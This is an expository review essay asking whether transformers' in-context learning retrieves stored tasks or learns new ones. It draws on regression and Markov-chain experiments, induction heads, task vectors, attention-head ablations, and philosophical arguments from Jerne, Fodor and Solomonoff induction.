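Retrieval can be more robust than learning. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), each prompt used one function from a fixed mixture of linear functions. The ideal predictor for this problem stores the functions and can only retrieve them. This predictor was less sensitive than the transformer to rescaled inputs, but the two behaved similarly under a task shift with altered coefficients.

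### Training on part of the task space

Goddard, Smith and colleagues, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, changed only the task. Each task was a list of ten coefficients whose squares add up to one, so it is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They chose one point as the pole and drew training tasks only from within a maximum angle of it. At a maximum of 15° the training tasks are all very similar, and at 180° they can come from anywhere on the sphere. They trained 12 networks, raising the maximum by 15° each time, and tested them with 50 examples per prompt on tasks at every angle from the pole.

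Networks trained on tasks from a cap of the sphere narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, including on the far side of the sphere, where the networks had seen no tasks. When the outputs had noise, the change between these two behaviours came at about 135°.

An ideal Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap can't do this, because when it sees many demonstrations of a task outside the cap, it settles on the nearest task inside. If the cap ends at 120° and the right task is at 175°, the nearest task inside is 55° away, so the squared error is 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The networks with wide caps did far better, so they were not choosing among the tasks in the training range. Even some networks below the transition, with caps of 45°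 or more, beat this Bayesian on distant tasks.

Goddard and colleagues also compared the networks with least squares on the same prompts. On tasks inside their own range, networks with caps up to about 90° beat least squares when prompts had few demonstrations, because their narrow prior was correct there. With long prompts, the 15° network did worse than least squares. Networks above the transition performed much like least squares, except that their error didn't fall to exactly zero after ten noise-free demonstrations.

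The angle of the transition stayed near 120° for problems with different numbers of variables and for networks with two, three or ten layers, but the threshold number of training tasks that Raventós and colleagues found rose with the number of variables. In another 480 networks, the only ones that did well across the whole sphere had been trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

The result is less striking than "training on a subset" suggests, because in ten dimensions a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface. Every task outside the cap is also the negative of a task inside it, so the training range already included the same function with the signs of its outputs reversed. This still counts as task learning as defined here, because the coefficients come from the prompt.

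### Inside and outside the span

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of such successes. Suppose that some training tasks use only the first two input variables and the rest use only the third and fourth. A task that uses the first and third together has zero probability in training, but it is a combination of directions that training covered. Kwon and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, given long enough prompts, solves any task in the span of its training tasks, meaning any task it could build by adding and scaling them. If the test tasks tilt out of that span by an angle θ, the error is

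*q* sin² θ + σ²

where *q* is the number of dimensions in the span and σ² is the noise variance. At 90°, as with a task that uses only a fifth variable, the network does no better than always answering zero, however many demonstrations it gets. A larger transformer behaved the same way in their experiments.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that apparent success outside the training distribution happens because the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. On this view, success on an unseen task may show only that the weights encode a wide family of tasks. But the span can't be the whole explanation for ordinary transformers. A 15° cap spans the whole space, because it contains tasks that lean slightly in each of the ten directions, yet the network trained on it still failed elsewhere on the sphere.

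How strongly training covers each direction also matters. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the error of a similar simplified network for any mismatch between the pretraining tasks and the test tasks. More pretraining tasks reduced the error when the two were well aligned, but could increase it when they were poorly aligned. A model's failure on an unfamiliar task after more varied pretraining is therefore not proof that it has merely memorised more tasks.

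### Combinations of familiar functions

Pretraining can also cover several families of functions. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 variables, half with all coefficients nonzero and half with only two nonzero. After 16 demonstrations, it did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone, even though it had to infer the family from the prompt.

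A network trained on straight lines and cosine waves could fit either, but when the demonstrations followed a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. Its predictions also failed on waves with frequencies that were extremely rare in pretraining.

The network seems to retrieve the family of functions and learn the particular function from the prompt, since the slope of a new line still has to come from there. Its failure on sums doesn't rule out learning. A statistics program that fits a line and a wave separately and keeps the better fit would also fail on the sum, even though it estimates its slopes from the data.

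*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes a network whose task is to generate new points that follow the same pattern as the points in its prompt. Given points along a smiling mouth, a shape absent from its training, the network generated more points along the same curve. The paper presents this as evidence that the network wasn't selecting among memorised components. The result counts against retrieval of whole shapes, but a network could produce much the same picture by placing each new point between two neighbouring points from the prompt, which is closer to copying.

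A model can also succeed on an unfamiliar task by chaining retrievals, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it into French. Tong and colleagues show that the error on such a task is at most the accumulated error of its steps, so longer chains are riskier.

### Formal tasks given to language models

De Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) is a large study of distribution shift in language models. He starts from a version of PAC learnability in which the learner must succeed even when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the examples. Since this definition doesn't restrict how the learner works, a frozen model with examples in its prompt can qualify. He concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but that how well it works has to be tested experimentally.

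This is more demanding than the usual framework, though he presents it as a rewording. Standard PAC learning allows the examples and test inputs to come from any distribution, as long as it is the same for both, so a learner that fails when the distribution changes can still meet its definition.

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. In the parity task, the model had to say whether a string of zeros and ones had an even number of zeros. Other tasks involved reversed strings, mazes or the balance in a vending machine. Programs generated the data, mostly from arbitrary symbols, so that the models would have to rely on the prompt. He also gave 5% of the items a wrong label, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

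Each task had one test set that matched the examples and four that were increasingly different from them. Only the inputs changed between test sets, not the task itself, and in most tasks the main change was longer inputs. The average string grew from 40 characters to 179 in the pattern-matching task and from 86 to 567 in the reversal task.

The prompts ranged from examples alone to full descriptions of the task and chain-of-thought prompts, which tell the model to write out a set series of steps before answering. In one variant, random words replaced the instructions but the examples stayed intact. The table gives the highest accuracy, in percent, averaged over the models. The last column shows the best of three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network), which de Wynter ran on five of the tasks.

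| Task | Best ordinary prompt | Random words as instructions | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Check a path that visits every point of a graph | 89 | 68 | – |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Parity | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Complete a path through a maze | 77 | 74 | – |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73 | 56 | 72 |
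| Check a full path through a maze | 63 | 54 | – |
| Check whether a string is reversed | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| Compute a vending machine's balance | 16 | 8 | – |

Accuracy generally rose with more examples and was highest with 50 to 100. On parity and pattern matching, the models did about as well with meaningless instructions as with real ones, so the examples must have supplied most of what they needed. On reversal, without real instructions, they scored no better than guessing. Their modest success on that task seems to have depended on the task description, and so perhaps on what they already knew about reversing strings.

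When every example in GPT-4o's prompt had the same label, its average accuracy was at least as high as with a normal mixture of labels. This also raises doubts about how much the models used the labels, because examples of only one class can teach a learner something but never show what the other class looks like.

Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, and it fell most with chain-of-thought prompts. The average slope was −1.4 for chain-of-thought and −0.4 or −0.5 for the other main prompt types. The spread of the scores suggests that the slopes are in percentage points per step between test sets. If so, the total drop was about six points with chain-of-thought and two with the others. GPT-4o lost about 11 points with chain-of-thought.

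De Wynter infers that in-context learning relies too much on incidental features of the examples and is not a robust way to learn. But he counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and when he excluded them, the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to see. Those prompts also spelled out a procedure, so the models didn't have to discover it from the examples. A model that makes more mistakes when it applies a given procedure to a longer string has trouble carrying out the procedure, whether it learned or retrieved it.

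His other argument is that accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks. A finite automaton, a very simple machine with no separate memory, can in principle both find a fixed pattern and check a path through a maze, but the models scored 94% on the first task and 63% on the second. This is good evidence that they don't have a general method for all such tasks. It is weaker evidence against learning, because two tasks in the same formal class can differ greatly in difficulty. In the test sets that matched the examples, inputs averaged 429 characters for the maze task and 40 for pattern matching.

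All four models date from 2024 or earlier. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which he expects to do better but still be brittle when the input distribution shifts.

### Failure in ordinary learners

Conventional methods also fail when the inputs change. A decision tree trained on the prices of homes of up to 200 square metres has learned from its data, but it gives every larger home the same price as some home near the top of that range. In de Wynter's experiments, the conventional methods got worse on shifted inputs in every task he tried them on except parity, where the strings didn't get longer.

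No learner can succeed on every task. Suppose a task assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight three-digit binary strings, and the prompt shows six of them. Four tasks fit those six examples, one for each way of labelling the remaining two strings. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets half of the remaining labels right on average. To do better, a learner has to favour some tasks over others before it sees the examples. A transformer gets these preferences from pretraining, and they will lead it to wrong answers on some tasks even if it learns very well on others.

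A fair test would give a conventional learner the same examples as the model. De Wynter's conventional methods had 2,000 training examples per task, while the models had at most 100 in the prompt. An experimenter could instead fit a decision tree to the 100 examples in a prompt without instructions, then compare how much accuracy the tree and the model each lose on the same shifted inputs. The model's general knowledge may still give it higher accuracy before the shift, so the loss is more informative than the accuracy itself. If both lose the same amount, the shifted inputs are probably just harder. If only the model loses accuracy, the experimenter still has to rule out formatting errors and trouble with long inputs before attributing the loss to retrieval.

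The direction of a network's errors can help show why it failed. If the demonstrations have a slope of 3, a retriever limited to slopes between −1 and 1 would answer as if the slope were 1. A network that had stored the wrong variance for its inputs would be off by the ratio of the stored and actual variances. One that copied would repeat the output of a nearby demonstration. Fitting a slope to the network's answers on many new inputs, as Akyürek and colleagues did with familiar tasks, would distinguish these cases, although all three might show the same average error.

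## What happens inside the model

Two processes can give the same answers but compute them differently. The retriever with 1,000 stored slopes answers almost exactly like a learner that estimates the slope, but its weights would contain the slopes and a way of selecting one, while the learner's would contain only a way of calculating a slope. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for this difference directly.

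Researchers rely mostly on two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, they replace the output of one part of the network with zeros or an average value and see what the model can no longer do. In patching, they copy a part's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see whether the answer changes to suit the first prompt.

### Attention heads and induction heads

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each token up to that point it computes a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that token. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's activations.

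Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers can predict "Potter" after a second "Harry". The earlier head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the activations for "Potter" record that "Harry" came before. When "Harry" appears again, the later head, called the induction head, attends to the token that has "Harry" recorded as its predecessor, which is "Potter", and raises the probability of that word. One layer isn't enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Potter" and the second "Harry" have no information in common until the earlier head supplies it.

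The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the weights contain a procedure rather than a table of pairs. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for small models without feedforward layers, but mostly correlations for large models.

### Two circuits in a small transformer

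Gibson, Cui and Reddy, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both retrieval and learning in a transformer with only two layers. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains, defined by tables of transition probabilities between ten states. The network had to predict the next state and could do so in four ways.

To see how the four differ, suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A, and the network stores two equally common chains. In both, A leads to either B or C, which always lead back to A. The probability that A leads to B is 0.6 in the first chain and 0.1 in the second.

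| Strategy | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|
| Count how often each state has occurred | 0.29 |
| Count which states have followed A | 0.67 |
| Identify the stored chain from the counts of single states, then use its table | 0.57 |
| Identify the stored chain from the counts of neighbouring pairs, then use its table | 0.57 |

The last two agree only because these chains are so simple. Usually the pairs say more about which chain it is.

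The network used a form of induction head to estimate transition probabilities from the prompt. The first attention layer recorded each state's predecessor, and the second found the earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged the states that had followed them.

To identify a stored chain, the network used a different circuit. It encoded each neighbouring pair of states as a vector λ, and the second attention layer averaged these vectors over the whole sequence without matching anything:

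φ = (1/*n*) × Σ λ(previous state, state)

The last feedforward layer combined φ, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, with the current state to produce the prediction. When they patched φ from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted using the first chain's transitions. They also found that φ encoded the posterior over the stored chains better than it encoded the transition frequencies in the prompt. This is very direct evidence of task retrieval, because the transition probabilities came from the weights.

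Which circuit a network used depended on the number of chains, K, and the length of training. Below about 94 chains, the network went on to memorise them. Above that, it abruptly developed the induction head and could predict sequences from new chains. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between the two circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with more chains. They tested this by slowing the formation of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold, and by giving the network the identity of each sequence's chain, which raised it about tenfold. Near 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting point either formed the induction head early or didn't form it at all within 50,000 training steps.

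The induction head didn't last when there were between about 94 and 7,000 chains. In that range, the network generalised for a time and then memorised. The researchers estimated the upper limit by extrapolation, because the generalising period grew longer as the number of chains approached it. They attribute this limit to capacity, mainly that of the last feedforward layer, which has to turn task vectors into transition probabilities. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from that part cut the limit to about a tenth. A threshold in the number of training tasks, like the one in the regression experiments, can therefore reflect either how quickly competing circuits form or limited capacity.

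### Gradient descent in an attention layer

There is an exact account of how attention could learn linear functions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that one attention layer without a softmax can carry out a step of gradient descent. The softmax is the operation that makes attention weights positive and makes them add up to one.

Suppose a linear model starts with all its coefficients at zero and takes one gradient step, with step size η, on the average squared error over *N* demonstrations. Its prediction for a new input is then

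(η/*N*) × Σ *y*ⱼ (*x*ⱼ · *x*_new)

An attention layer without softmax multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, and adds the results. If the keys are the demonstrated inputs, the query is the new input, and the values are the demonstrated outputs scaled by η/*N*, the layer computes exactly this sum.

For example, suppose the demonstrations map 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.2. Gradient descent moves the slope from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 3. The attention layer gives the demonstrations weights of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and gets 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. The layer can also reduce each demonstrated output by the amount a slope of 1 predicts, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer that repeats the calculation on these remainders adds 0.5 to the slope and raises the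 prediction to 4.5.

This shows only that suitable weights exist, so the researchers trained a single layer of this kind on linear functions. Its weights matched those in the construction except for a difference in scale. When the test inputs were larger than the training inputs, its error rose just as the error of gradient descent did. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a version that also transforms the inputs at each step.

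The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its output. When the researchers put these in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to merge them in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second. This merging resembles what the earlier head does in an induction circuit. The researchers caution that their results cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

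### Pretrained models and gradient descent

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that none of this shows how language models work, since these learn from ordinary text rather than lists of inputs and outputs. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also fixes the factor η/*N* in the weights, although *N* changes from prompt to prompt.

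The missing zeros are the weakest of these objections. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, and a network could do the same computation in other coordinates with hardly any zeros.

Changing the order of the demonstrations tests the comparison with gradient descent more directly, because gradient descent on the average error gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even with fine-tuning methods that are somewhat sensitive to order. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent. An approximate equivalence is still possible, since a model that processes text from left to right may treat early and late examples differently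 for unrelated reasons.

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets, giving both the same one to eight demonstrations. The ten most probable next tokens from the two methods overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples was only 42% accurate on news topics and 49% on film reviews. With 512 examples, it reached 69% and 75%, comparable to prompting with far fewer.

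This is convincing evidence that a prompt doesn't act like fine-tuning of the whole model. It is less relevant to von Oswald and colleagues' claim that gradient descent fits a small model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test that claim by fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, but acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the model that might play this role. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

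They also suggest that the model may recognise the task and use what it already knows about it. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish it, because gradient descent is only one way to learn. For example, the induction head that estimates transitions in the small transformer computes its answer from the prompt by counting and averaging, without gradient descent.

### Task vectors in language models

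In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) extracted task vectors from language models using prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They took the activations at the last arrow from a middle layer and patched them into a run on the bare prompt "Corn →". The model then tended to answer "Yellow", although the bare prompt contained no demonstrations. Across 18 tasks and seven models, patching preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy achieved with an ordinary prompt. Without the patch, the models answered only 10 to 20% of the bare prompts correctly.

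A patched vector can override the demonstrations. When the demonstrations showed the task of giving the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a letter-capitalising task, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

Hendel and colleagues describe the first half of the process as a learning algorithm that compresses the demonstrations into a vector, and the second half as applying the resulting rule. But their tasks included translation, capitals of countries and opposites, all of which the models knew from training. A vector that only pointed to a stored task would produce the same results. In the French-to-English task, the words most closely associated with the vector included "English", which wasn't in the prompt and looks like a name for a known task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures instead that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations,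 in which case it could also carry new content.

Work on task vectors also changed the view that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs can restore the right answer when the labels in a prompt have been shuffled, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy hardly more than removing random heads, as long as the top function vector heads were kept.

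Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads matter more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters guessing at random on synthetic sequences. The two kinds of head are also related, since many function vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

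### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis*, looked for separate heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had measured by changing the labels. A model stores a vector for each word it can output, and a head raises a word's probability by writing in the direction of that vector. If *a* is a head's output at the point where the answer begins, its recognition score is

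‖projection of *a* onto the space spanned by the label vectors‖

and its learning score is

average over wrong labels of *a* · (*w*_right − *w*_wrong) / recognition score

where *w* is a label's vector. The recognition score measures how strongly the head writes about the labels at all, and the learning score measures how well that part of its output favours the right one.

Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive". A head that writes (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of 4.2, but its learning score is 0 because it promotes both labels equally. A head that writes (0.5, −0.5, 4) has a recognition score of 0.7 and a learning score of 1.4, the highest possible here.

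Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of attention heads by each score from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that matched a label in the prompt from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30 points but cut that share by only about 10. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference. The two sets of heads therefore have fairly separate functions.

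But the names of both jobs are somewhat misleading. "Recognition" here means identifying the permitted answer words, which a model can do for "foo" and "bar" without having stored any task. The learning heads attended mostly to the text the model had to classify, not to the demonstrations. If that text praises a film and the labels are "positive" and "negative", a head can favour the right label using only what the model learned in pretraining, and its learning score would be just as high as if it had used a pairing from the prompt.

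Removing the learning heads also lowered accuracy when the labels were arbitrary symbols, so these heads contribute when the pairing between sentiment and symbol has to come from the prompt. But they may only detect that the review is favourable, while other heads retrieve the symbol for favourable reviews.

### A circuit that demonstrations amplify

One finding seems at first to favour retrieval. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies prompts in which each example has three arbitrary words, and the third word repeats either the first (the pattern ABA) or the second (ABB). The model has to complete a new example. Earlier work had found a three-stage circuit for this task. One group of attention heads represents the words by their place in the pattern, another works out how the pattern continues, and a third retrieves the actual word.

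Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completed ABA correctly 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. The circuit was already identifiable after one example, when the model usually failed. With more examples, the circuit consisted of largely the same heads, but the effect of individual heads increased as much as eightfold. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and noisier in Qwen 3 4B.

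Wessel then patched the circuit's activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, which raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. Accuracy on prompts with no examples rose from 1% to 56% when she patched 16 of the model's 208 heads. Given the same prompt, the model produced either the first or the second word, depending on which pattern the patched activations came from. She concludes that demonstrations supply input to a "latent computation" and don't specify a new one.

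Because the weights are frozen, the circuit had to exist before the demonstrations. The new information is that the model uses the same heads after ten examples as after one. The patches don't show that the model had stored the answer, because the patched activations came from prompts with ten demonstrations of the rule.

The circuit might be a general procedure that can represent many patterns, or a switch between two familiar ones. If it is a switch, the demonstrations would only select a stored task. An experiment with two rules can't distinguish these possibilities, but one with many longer and stranger patterns might. Wessel saw the same growth in letter-string puzzles, which is some evidence that amplification isn't limited to the two patterns.

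### Where the content of the answer comes from

As with invented tasks, it is more useful to ask which parts of an answer come from the weights and which from the prompt. The small transformer learned both circuits during training, so both were stored in its weights. One circuit also used transition probabilities stored there, while the other got them from the prompt.

Gao and Gao traced this division in their circuit for arbitrary labels, which copies the label whose class matches that of the new sentence. The circuit can match classes because heads in the middle layers record, at each label in the prompt, the class of the sentence before it. The prompt determines which label goes with which class, but the classes themselves come from the weights. When the classes depended on something the model didn't represent in a simple form, such as the third letter of a word, no number of demonstrations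 helped. The rest of the circuit could still use these classes if they were supplied, though it couldn't construct them. When the researchers wrote the class into the activations at the labels by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

They also measured how much the demonstrations and prior knowledge contribute when the labels are meaningful. They ran each prompt twice, once with the natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the labels swapped. Let R be the part of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the meaning of the words. The preference for the demonstrated label is then R + P with natural labels and R − P with swapped ones, so half the sum of the two results gives R and half the difference gives P. In their three models, R was 2.7 to 2.9 nats and P was 2.2 to 2.7, so learned pairing and stored meaning contributed almost equally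 to the same answer. The part that followed meaning was computed mostly outside the circuit. The learning heads favour the right label, but that alone does not show which part they belong to.

Even knowing a circuit's layout, we can't tell whether it retrieves or learns. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with no induction head, which could only average pairs of states into a task vector and decode it. When they trained it on few chains, it retrieved them. With very many training chains and a vector that had room for about 100 numbers (one for each entry in a ten-by-ten table), it predicted new chains almost as well as the best method that estimates transitions from the prompt. The vector then had to carry the transition frequencies themselves. A task vector in a language model could likewise contain either a pointer to a stored task or a description of a new one, and patching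 it into another prompt would change the answer either way.

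## Whether the distinction is coherent

A model that works out a slope from its demonstrations is choosing one from all the slopes it can represent. Described this way, it differs from the retriever with 1,000 stored slopes only in having more slopes to choose from. The description fits every learner, because none can reach a conclusion it cannot represent. Some thinkers have inferred that all learning is selection from what the learner already has. If they are right, learning is retrieval from a large enough store, and the experiments on language models have measured only the size of that store.

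The argument is much older than language models, and one of its clearest versions comes from research on antibodies.

### Selection and instruction in the immune system

An antibody is a protein that fits and binds to a particular foreign molecule, called an antigen. *The Immune System*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, describes how explanations of this fit changed. Paul Ehrlich thought that an animal's genes specify a receptor for every antigen it could meet. Karl Landsteiner then showed that animals make antibodies even against artificial substances, which none of their ancestors could have encountered. This led to an influential theory, from 1930, that the antigen acts as a mould and the body shapes the antibody around it.

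Niels Jerne's *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955) proposed instead that an animal has a wide variety of antibodies before the antigen arrives. The antigen selects the ones that fit, and the body makes more of them. This explained why antibodies quickly outnumber the antigens that were supposed to be their moulds, and why the body responds faster to a second infection.

Jerne saw that the same reasoning might apply to learning. In a passage from 1966, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Niels K. Jerne Quotes*, he compares his theory to Plato's *Meno*. Socrates argues there that nobody can search for what they don't know, because they wouldn't know what to look for, and he concludes that learning is recollection. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, a later chapter of Cziko's book, quotes Jerne's list of cases where biologists replaced a theory of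 instruction with one of selection. Jerne wondered whether the same would happen with the brain, and suggested that "perhaps learning is not learning either".

But the immune system selects from an incomplete store. Animals inherit antibody genes as fragments. Each developing cell shuffles and joins these fragments, adding random pieces of DNA. After an antigen has selected a cell, the cell's descendants mutate, and those that bind best multiply further. The best-fitting antibody may not have existed in the body when the antigen arrived.

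In his Nobel lecture, *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System*, Jerne (1984) accepted both points. He stressed that the first antibodies to respond existed before the antigen arrived, but he also described the mutations. He called the repertoire "open-ended", Noam Chomsky's term for the set of possible sentences in a language. A mouse has at most about 100 million kinds of antibody at a time. The variable part of an antibody has two chains of about 100 amino acids each, and with 20 kinds of amino acid there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible sequences. Many wouldn't fold into a stable protein, but the body can still make vastly more kinds of antibody than it ever holds.

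### Learning a concept by testing hypotheses

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the argument its best-known form in 1975, at a debate between Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. His paper appears in the proceedings, Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning*, under the heading "On the impossibility of acquiring 'more powerful' structures".

Suppose someone sorts cards into "zib" and "not zib", and a learner works out that the zib cards are the red squares. According to Fodor, the learner does this by forming hypotheses about what "zib" means and testing them against the cards. But to test the hypothesis that zib cards are red and square, the learner must already be able to think of something as red and square. The learner can therefore find out which hypothesis is true, but can't gain a concept they were unable to express before. Fodor concluded that the basic concepts must be innate.

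Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who organised the debate, went further in 1989 and proposed that scientists stop using the word "learning". He preferred to describe a child as setting the parameters of an innate grammar. For example, Italian allows a sentence to omit its subject and English doesn't. On this theory, both settings are available from birth and a child needs only enough experience to choose between them, which is very close to task retrieval.

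Fodor's argument is about what a learner can express, not what it knows. The learner who could already think "red and square" still had to learn that "zib" meant that. Task learning, as defined here, requires only that the weights didn't already encode the mapping, so a model can learn a task without gaining the ability to express anything new.

The number of things a learner can express is also a poor guide to what it stores. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 possible kinds of card, and a category can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible categories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A learner that can express any of these categories can't store a list of them all. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* makes a related distinction. It classes Fodor's and Chomsky's views with theories in which the knowledge is there from the start,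 and reserves "selection" for processes that generate new variants and test them.

### An ideal learner with a fixed list

Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the hardest case for anyone who wants to separate learning from selection. It considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence *x* is then

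M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the values of M for each way of continuing the sequence.

For example, suppose the method considers three programs. The first has 4 bits and prints 010101…, the second has 6 bits and prints 011011…, and the third has 7 bits and prints 010000…. Their weights are 1/16, 1/64 and 1/128. After the sequence 01, all three are still possible. The first and third predict 0 and the second predicts 1, so the probability of 0 is 9/11, or about 82%. If the next symbol is 1, the first and third are ruled out and the second gets all the weight. The second program was on the list from the beginning, as was every program the method could select.

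This re-weighting is enough to limit the total prediction error. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a computable process generates the data and its shortest program has K bits, the expected total squared error over an endless sequence is at most K ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit program. Because this limit is finite, the predictions eventually have almost no error, whichever computable process generated the data.

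It makes sense to count re-weighting a fixed set of possibilities as learning in some cases and retrieval in others, depending on what the set contains and how much evidence is needed to choose among its members. If it were always retrieval, one of the best theoretical ideals of learning would be pure retrieval.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of its optimality properties. Grau-Moya and colleagues nevertheless tried to approximate it with networks. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from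 longer programs were harder to predict.

The transformers trained on this data also did slightly better than guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. After training on sequences of 256 symbols, they failed on sequences of 1,024, so they were far from universal predictors. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks reproduce the universality of Solomonoff induction. But the networks could hardly have stored the programs, because training used 64 million sequences and there are about 10⁴² strings of 50 instructions, although many of them print the same thing.

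### How much the store contributes

Linear functions can illustrate what happens as a retriever's store grows. Suppose a function has eight coefficients, each with 1,024 possible values. Each coefficient takes 10 bits to specify, so the whole function takes 80. A retriever stores a list of equally likely functions and uses the prompt to identify one of them.

| Functions on the list | Bits the prompt must supply | Bits the list supplies |
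|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 70 |
| About a million | 20 | 60 |
| All 2⁸⁰ | 80 | 0 |

When the list has 1,024 functions, the prompt only has to identify one of them, and the list supplies most of the detail. A list of every function doesn't help, because the prompt still has to specify all eight coefficients, just as it would for a learner with no list. Similarly, in a library of every possible book, a book's shelf mark would have to be about as long as the book.

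In a sense, learning is retrieval from a large enough store, but only because a store that contains everything does nothing to narrow down the solution. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how much of the solution comes from the prompt and how much from the weights. Lin and Lee's division of a Bayesian update into re-weighting and shifting is also a matter of degree, and code length offers one way to estimate the prompt's share. Solomonoff induction fits this account, since a program of K bits starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and the data have to supply roughly K bits to single it out.

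The complete list of functions is also impossible to store, because it would have about 10²⁴ entries and GPT-3 has only 175 billion weights. A network that can handle any of these functions must contain a way of constructing them, which takes far less space, so it can represent a task without having stored it.

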